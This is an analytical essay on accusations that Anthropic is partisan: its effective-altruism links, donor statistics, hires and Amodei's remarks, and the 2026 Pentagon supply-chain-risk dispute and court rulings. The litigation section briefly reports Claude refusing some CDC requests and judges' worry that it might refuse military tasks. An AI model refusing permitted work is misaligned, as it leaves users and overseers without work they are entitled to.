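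This trust is a better place to look for the influence of effective altruism than the list of investors. The first five trustees Anthropic named, in 2023, included Zach Robinson, who was then running an organisation at the centre of the movement, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former manager at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. In 2025 the trust added Richard Fontaine, who had advised the Republican senator John McCain on foreign policy. The trustees have real power over the company, but nobody has shown that they used it to make Anthropic favour a party or a bill.

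### Former officials

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) cites a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Sacks took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda. Two of the best known are Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who now leads Anthropic's national security policy.

Fox News compiled a longer list in March 2026. Sarah Heck, whom Anthropic had just made head of public policy, worked on the National Security Council under Obama and in 2020 posted an article with the hashtag "#DumpTrump". Maya Humes, who handles policy communications, worked on Biden's 2020 campaign and then throughout his administration. Others had worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Jay Inslee, later the Democratic governor of Washington State.

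Fox also named Republicans. Mary Croghan served in the first Trump administration, Leah Graham worked for George W. Bush and the Republican National Committee, and Jared Powell worked for two Republican members of the House. Chris Liddell, another former Trump official, sits on Anthropic's board. Roy Blunt, a former senator, and Josh Hodges, a former national security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson, are on an advisory council.

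The Democrats on Fox's list are more numerous among the staff who deal with the public and the press. This may reflect the politics of the people hiring, but it can also be explained by who was looking for work. Hundreds of officials need new jobs when their party loses the White House, and Biden's had dealt with AI policy more recently than anyone else. A company hiring in early 2025 would have found few experienced Republicans available, because many were joining the new administration.

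Former officials can bring their old employer's views with them, and Biden officials had helped write the chip export rules that the Trump administration scrapped. Ben Buchanan's opposition to the Gulf chip deal lends Sacks's inference some support on this issue. But Amodei had his own reasons for wanting tighter chip controls, so the hires could as easily be a result of the company's policy as a cause of it.

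Hodges, a Republican, answered the "woke" charge in comments to Fox. He said that the military had used Anthropic's tools in operations and that the company had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He called this "putting America first." Hodges advises Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral, but others can check his claims about what the company did.

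### What Amodei has said about Trump

Amodei fairly clearly favours Democrats and opposes Trump. He made the "feudal warlord" remark, endorsed Kamala Harris, and called Trump a "serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law" in a Facebook post that Fox dates to 2018 and he later deleted. The Washington Examiner counted more than $214,000 in donations from him to Democratic candidates and committees. In March 2026 The Information published a memo in which he suggested the administration was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-style praise". He apologised for the memo.

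These statements explain why Trump's allies dislike Amodei. They are weaker evidence about how he runs Anthropic, because other technology executives had similar records and the administration forgave them. The Washington Examiner noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI once compared Trump to Hitler and gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign, but later praised Trump and became a partner in his plan for AI data centres. Past support for Democrats does not settle a person's current politics, since Anthropic's two most prominent accusers both backed Hillary Clinton in 2016. Sacks gave money to support her, and Andreessen endorsed her.

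Anthropic's founders can also change or display their politics when it helps. Tom Brown, a co-founder who deals with the White House for the company, now says privately that he and his wife are allies of the Republican Party. In *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, Shultz (2026) found that Brown gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, a Democratic congressional candidate whom wealthy effective altruists supported. Shultz considers it convenient that Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, during the company's fight with the Pentagon.

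### The 99.8 per cent figure

The most quoted claim about Anthropic's donors is that its circle has given over $200 million to political causes, 99.8 per cent of it to Democrats. Breitbart published a version that attributes $110 million to Moskovitz, $20 million to Hastings and $998,000 to Anthropic's employees, who gave about 82 per cent of it to Democrats. The shares below are based on an assumed total of exactly $200 million.

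| Donor | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | $110 million | 55% |
| Hastings | $20 million | 10% |
| Anthropic employees | $998,000 | 0.5% |
| Everyone else | about $69 million | 34.5% |

Employees gave one dollar in every 200 of the total. Even if they had given all their money to Republicans, the total would still have been more than 99 per cent Democratic, so the figure contains almost no information about their politics.

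The remaining $69 million or so must come from other backers. The Washington Examiner's list includes Schmidt and Bankman-Fried, and the Bull Moose Project's includes Hoffman. Bankman-Fried lost his shares when FTX went bankrupt, and Moskovitz has been a large Democratic donor since 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Their political giving would be much the same if the company had never been founded.

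Other counts include different groups of people. The Washington Examiner's 2025 total was $174 million, which the newspaper said included investors. The Bull Moose Project's total is $611 million, with $135 million from Moskovitz, and it too puts the Democratic share at 99.8 per cent. The percentage could be the same for a larger total, since adding more big Democratic donors would hardly change it. But Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's press release for the same research, applies the percentage to fewer people, saying that 99.8 per cent of donations by Anthropic's "founder, board, and employee" groups went to Democrats. Moynihan (2026), in *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, a New York Post opinion piece, repeated this narrower claim in November.

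Breitbart's numbers allow a rough check of the press release. Adding Hastings's $20 million to the employees' $998,000 gives about $21 million. If all of his money went to Democrats, the Democratic share is:

(20 + 0.82 × 0.998) / 20.998 ≈ 99.1%

That is close to the press release's figure, but Hastings gave 95 per cent of the money, all before he joined the board. Without his donations the share is still a lopsided 82 per cent.

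The same method makes OpenAI look like a Republican company. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2025. OpenAI's employees gave about $296,000 in the second quarter of 2026, all of it to Democrats. Added together, the donations are nearly 99 per cent Republican. The two sums cover different periods, but a few more quarters of staff donations would not change the result much.

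The "$43 billion" in the title of the Bull Moose report combines $5.9 billion already spent with $37.8 billion that donors have only promised. By the report's own figures, political donations make up $611 million, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Open Philanthropy's grants also pay for malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, which the press release counts as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

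Much of the promised money comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Moynihan put the potential value at over $100 billion and predicted that it would fund Democrats. American law bars charities from campaigning for candidates, so the founders' charitable gifts cannot go directly to Democratic campaigns. The gifts could still pay for research and advocacy that helps one side, on a scale that no AI safety donor has yet matched, and critics have good reason to watch where the money goes.

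### What the employees give

The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing* includes the Daily Caller's count of federal filings for April to June 2026, which compares staff at five companies.

| Company | Total | To Democrats | To Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,616,000 | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Google | $608,000 | 72.4% | 1.8% |
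| OpenAI | $296,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Meta | $245,000 | over 65% | 22% |
| xAI | $1,641 | 63% | 37% |

Anthropic's staff gave far more money than staff at Google, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. They favoured Democrats by about five to one, which is less lopsided than at Google or OpenAI but more so than at Meta. The Google and Meta totals may include people who have nothing to do with AI, and the xAI figures cover too little money to be informative.

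One researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave $500,000 of Anthropic's total to Dream NYC, a group that supported Alex Bores, a New York Democrat and leading advocate of AI regulation. Without that donation, the Democratic share falls to about 55 per cent, assuming the count treated it as Democratic. About 18 per cent of the staff's money went to neither party. Most of that may have gone to AnthroPAC, the employees' political committee, which collected over $275,000 in the quarter and gave slightly more to Republicans than to Democrats.

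Many of the donations also seem to be about AI. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, lists $263,000 from Anthropic employees for Bores's campaign and $202,000 for Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Bores and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener. Their company's president was funding the other side, so they most likely gave because they wanted AI regulation. But both candidates are Democrats, and a partisan donor might have chosen them too. Donations to Republicans who favour AI rules, or to Democrats who oppose them, would separate the two motives better.

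When asked about the donations, Anthropic said its staff make them "as private citizens" and care about how governments handle AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

That answer does not cover the company's own donations. Days before the November 2026 election, Anthropic gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and voter turnout efforts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), citing a New York Post report. The state party received $525,000. A party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats and defeat a ballot measure that Trump supported. Democrats control California's legislature, so any company that wants influence there has a reason to give to them. Even so, the donations are firmer evidence of partisan giving than the 99.8 per cent figure,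 though they came a year after Sacks's accusation and so cannot explain why he made it.

### The memo of September 2026

By September 2026 the administration was attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

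Later that month a memo began to circulate inside the White House. Axios obtained it, and *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) identifies its author only as a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", names both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network, and calls the family and funding ties "The Anthropic knot".

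The memo presents effective altruism as a fringe cult that puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It mentions Bankman-Fried, and it brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting those subjects to Amodei.

Parts of this caricature are based on fact. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, argued in 1972 that people should help strangers abroad as readily as a child drowning in front of them. Some effective altruists fund work on shrimp welfare, and those who call themselves longtermists think protecting future generations should be a top priority. But an adviser who wants to show that Anthropic's policies are wrong has to discuss the policies. A person can reject effective altruists' views on shrimp welfare and still want AI companies to publish their safety plans.

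The memo also exaggerates Amodei's role. *Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer in The Standard, traces the movement's organisations to Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who started GiveWell in 2007, and to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Amodei knew some of these people well, but he did not found either group.

A second hostile document reached the White House a few days later, before Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported that the document accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties" and imitated Trump's style of posting. Nobody has established who wrote it. Relations improved despite the two documents, and by 1 October Trump was saying that he liked Amodei.

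Some of the hostility is personal as well as political. One senior official told Axios that when Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting with Trump months earlier, White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for him. Some Democrats dislike effective altruism too. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

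### How Anthropic describes its connection

Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruist". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement. The company says he does not identify as an effective altruist but sympathises with some of the movement's tenets, according to Axios material reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI's man of the moment* (2026).

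These statements are probably true, but they don't rule out close ties to effective altruism. The movement has no membership list, so a person can share its ideas, friends and donors and still truthfully decline the label. Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. In March 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused the company of not being candid about these ties. It pointed out that Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first hundred people to sign Giving What We Can's pledge to donate a tenth of their income.

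Anthropic has had good reasons to distance itself from effective altruism, first after Bankman-Fried's fraud and again after the White House turned against the movement. But it would probably have done better to say frankly that several founders came out of the movement, took its concern about AI seriously and left other parts of it behind. That account would have been consistent with the public record and would have left less for the memo to expose.

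### When is a tie evidence of bias?

Money can bias honest people. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer, which stood to profit from a favourable result, with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were about 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked, and the reviewers could not explain the gap by the usual flaws in method.

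Ties are weaker evidence where the funder and the recipient would have agreed anyway. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

odds of steering after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if donors steer) / P(evidence if they only agree)

Accusers have offered many examples of ties such as investments, but none of a company dropping a policy soon after a donor objected to it. The second kind of evidence would be stronger, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a donor who steers a company has a 90 per cent chance of having invested in it, and a donor who merely agrees with it has a 60 per cent chance. Learning of the investment then multiplies the odds of steering by 1.5. Suppose also that the company has a 30 per cent chance of dropping a policy the week after the donor objects to it if the donor steers the company, and a 3 per cent chance otherwise.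 Learning that the company did so multiplies the odds by ten.

The timing fits shared belief fairly well. Amodei was writing about the dangers of badly specified goals in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. He already moved in the same circles as Karnofsky and may have been influenced earlier, but that would be friends persuading each other rather than a donor buying a position.

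Anthropic has also disagreed with groups that Moskovitz funds. In 2024, it asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill that the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. If the same donors controlled both organizations, Anthropic would have had little reason to fight over the bill. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $100 billion by late September 2026, so neither these donors nor any early investor could threaten the company by withholding funds.

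The non-profits are in a weaker position, because many of them depend on Open Philanthropy for a large share of their budgets and would struggle to replace that money. Open Philanthropy can skew which views are represented in the field by choosing whom to fund, even if it never asks anyone to change a conclusion. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and a funder supports 40 of the worried ones and 10 of the others. Policymakers who meet only the funded researchers will think that four in five experts are worried, even if every researcher is sincere. This is the best version of the complaint Sriram Krishnan made in October 2025, and it deserves more attention than the claims about Anthropic's investors. Open Philanthropy does not exclude sceptics, since it gave a grant to Arvind Narayanan's project, but one grant is not enough to establish that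 its choices are balanced.

### The accusers' interests

Sacks had money at stake while he shaped AI policy. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, which requires finding that the interest is too small to affect the integrity of their work. The White House gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held 708 technology investments, personally or through his firm, Craft Ventures, and that at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI.

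That count has some of the same weakness as the 99.8 per cent figure. Official filings classed hundreds of the companies as software or hardware businesses, and by 2025 almost any software company could claim a tie to AI. Most of them would never train a frontier model or be covered by a law like SB 53. The value of his stakes in companies that his decisions affected would be a more useful number, but his public filings did not give it in full.

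Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and sold the kinds of AI investments that ethics officials told him to sell, and that government service had cost him money.

Andreessen Horowitz has a more direct interest in the rules for frontier developers. It has invested in OpenAI and xAI. It has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which Zeff thought might soon reach the thresholds in the laws Anthropic supports. The firm says it speaks for "little tech", small companies that cannot afford lobbyists. Ben Horowitz, its other founder, wrote in 2023 that it would back politicians of either party who supported its view of technology.

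Anthropic's ties to its donors do not show that they bought its opinions, and by the same standard, these investments do not show that Andreessen's opinions were bought. He was arguing that software would transform the economy for the better in 2011, long before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI, and he invests in companies that fit this belief. Sacks may likewise have bought AI shares because he was already optimistic about AI.

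Unlike Moskovitz, Sacks held public office. Conflict-of-interest law is stricter with officials because they can use the government's power to raise the value of what they own, while a donor has to persuade someone else to act. The nearest equivalent on the other side is the Horizon Institute's fellowship programme in Washington. Most fellows are junior and do not own shares in the companies they advise on, but a donor with a stake in Anthropic was helping to pay people who worked on AI policy inside the government. Publishing each fellow's funding and assignments, and the value of Sacks's remaining investments, would let outsiders judge both arrangements.

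## What happened when the government acted against Anthropic?

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump had already ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A California judge ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, which was still in force in early December. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the dispute in ideological terms, but it began over a contract clause that the Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept. Ideology explains the harshness of the government's reaction better than it explains how the dispute began.

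### A contract for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

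Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on the military's version of Claude than on the commercial one. The Pentagon could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of seeing or blocking what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

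In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

Amodei objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons for different reasons. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about a person that no analyst had time to combine, but a model could combine them for millions of people. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Anthropic's tests had convinced him that Claude could not yet do the job safely, and a mistake could kill people.

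On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. In the heading above the instruction, he promised less "Utopian Idealism" and more "Hard-Nosed Realism". The order covered every supplier, not only Anthropic.

The emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, remained polite, but the public argument was sharper. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democratic governments, and he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

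### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the military should not force a company to supply a product that endangers the military.

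On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" run by "Leftwing nut jobs", and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He warned that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

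A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", which he also called "defective altruism". He said the company really wanted a veto over military operations. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

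The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

The formal justification came after these announcements. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

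### Amodei's message to staff and OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei wrote to Anthropic's employees the same day, calling the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater" and many of the public claims about it "straight up lies". He told them the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept its red lines.

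The Information published the message on 4 March, including the remark about "dictator-style praise" for which Amodei later apologised. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement. The leak may have ended the talks, but the emails Lin describes end that day and do not show whether it did. The leak did not cause the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but government lawyers cited the message in court.

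OpenAI later said in a July statement that its Pentagon contracts didn't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits look much like the ones Anthropic had wanted. If the Pentagon accepted such limits from OpenAI, it can't have objected to Anthropic simply for wanting limits.

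But contracts with similar headings can differ in who decides whether a use breaks the limit, and in whether the limit forbids anything that the law allows. OpenAI said that companies should "help inform" decisions about military AI and "not make them alone", which suggests that it left more to the government. Amodei clearly thought OpenAI's protections were weak. Comparing the two sets of contract terms would show whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for something it accepted from a competitor.

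### What the designation does

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip faulty parts or malicious code into military computers. That law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops, if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first decide in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain the decision to Congress.

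The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. Anthropic therefore had to fight the two designations in different courts.

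Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation under the 2010 law unprecedented. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using that law described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic is an American company that the Pentagon had vetted, and it stated its restrictions openly, whereas a saboteur would hide them. The Pentagon could have dropped the contract and bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

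Hegseth's ban on commercial activity went further than the designations. The government's lawyers conceded in court that he had no legal authority for it. They argued that he could not have meant it literally, but he never withdrew it.

### Anthropic's claims and the government's defence

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It claimed that the government had exceeded the limits in both laws and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Its most important claim was that the government had retaliated against it for speech protected by the First Amendment.

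A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted.

The government's lawyers argued that this was a contract dispute and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything in public. Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then dropped Michael's claim and argued that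 Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a future model.

It also cited three incidents. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. While speaking to a Pentagon contractor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

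Anthropic had answers to the last two. Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the operation, and Anthropic had worked with the CDC to solve the agency's problem. The December meeting is harder to judge, because Anthropic could regard an offer to make exceptions as flexibility, while an officer who had to phone a company for permission during an attack would think the company had a veto.

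### Two courts, opposite conclusions

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
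| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

Lin's March order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the D.C. Circuit judges were more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April they described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. They weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as the United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the dispute. But the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

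In August Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the officials' own words, including Trump's and Hegseth's posts and Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon's records contained no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement.

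Lin also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. She found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered a less intrusive measure. She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and ruled for a few agencies that had taken no relevant action.

Her conclusion that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the clause is less convincing. She based it on the government telling her that it would have worried about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company if it accepted the clause, which is good evidence that the clause mattered to him, even if Anthropic's public statements mattered too.

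Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They rejected Anthropic's argument that the 2018 act covers only malicious conduct, and held that the company "manipulates" Claude under the act when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. He cited the tasks Claude had already refused for government users and the dispute over the military operation.

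Katsas and Rao rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. They also thought wartime urgency excused the lack of advance notice, and that Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond afterwards.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

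Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin. George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson, so she does not fit a simple partisan explanation of the rulings.

The different wording of the laws explains some of the disagreement, because a company that is not an "adversary" under the 2010 law may still be a "person" who can manipulate a product under the 2018 act. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called the two findings inconsistent.

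The courts were also judging measures of very different breadth. The D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from Pentagon systems and defence work, which the Pentagon might well have imposed over the contract clause alone. Lin also had to explain a ban covering every federal agency and a boycott by every military contractor, which the contract clause does not explain well. The courts still conflict over the designation under the 2010 law, which Lin also found retaliatory.

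The majority's broad reading of the 2018 act could affect companies outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a logistics company that refused to send workers into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply-chain risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* noted that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into a way to pressure domestic ones.

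On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before he formally justified it. They had served under presidents of both parties, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, but the best known, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, had worked for Democrats.

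On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought one likely here because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by 2 December.

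For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment blocks the wider measures, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may use it for business unrelated to the military. On 1 December, Anthropic's cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 became available to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

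### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The administration's best argument, which does not depend on Anthropic's politics, is that Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and they answer to voters. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions creates rules that voters did not choose and cannot change through elections. The problem grows if suppliers have different rules, or if one changes its rules after the military has come to depend on its product.

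Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a commander cannot plan around a critical system if the supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it. In November the institute cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models in support of the Pentagon, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

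This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed its right to do so, but it doesn't justify stopping the Treasury from using Claude or making private companies cut their ties with Anthropic. If the military could not manage without Claude, Hegseth might have been able to compel Anthropic to supply it under the Defense Production Act, which Congress had approved. He threatened to use the act but did not.

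The argument also depends on "lawful" being a meaningful limit. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, officials could legally do things that Congress never considered and that voters might oppose. People who want elected representatives to decide should therefore want Congress to write the rules. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon's clause leaves many of these choices to the executive branch.

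### How far did ideology drive the decision?

The officials' language is the clearest evidence of ideological hostility. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics and supposed philosophy instead of saying that it had refused an essential term. "Woke" described the dispute poorly, since neither restriction concerned race, gender or diversity. Michael's memo mentioned possible "hidden biases", but Lin's account of it includes no complaint that Claude's answers leaned left, the problem that Trump's order against "woke AI" was meant to address.

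Support for Anthropic's position also crossed party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians all filed briefs on its side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon before the September ruling, written by Thayer. The briefs for Anthropic are evidence that a person could favour the restrictions without being progressive, but not of what Trump or Hegseth believed.

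The officials' conduct suggests they were less hostile than they sounded. Hegseth praised Claude three days before he banned it. Michael was still trying to agree on a contract with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation. If they had seriously believed that Anthropic might sabotage American forces, they would have had no reason to want a contract with it. Lin thought the government would have made a deal quietly once it punished Anthropic in public.

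The Pentagon also kept using Claude. Its 180-day deadline expired at the start of September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last classified work to other models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since replacing a model takes time and a sudden shutdown during a war might have been more dangerous than a slow one.

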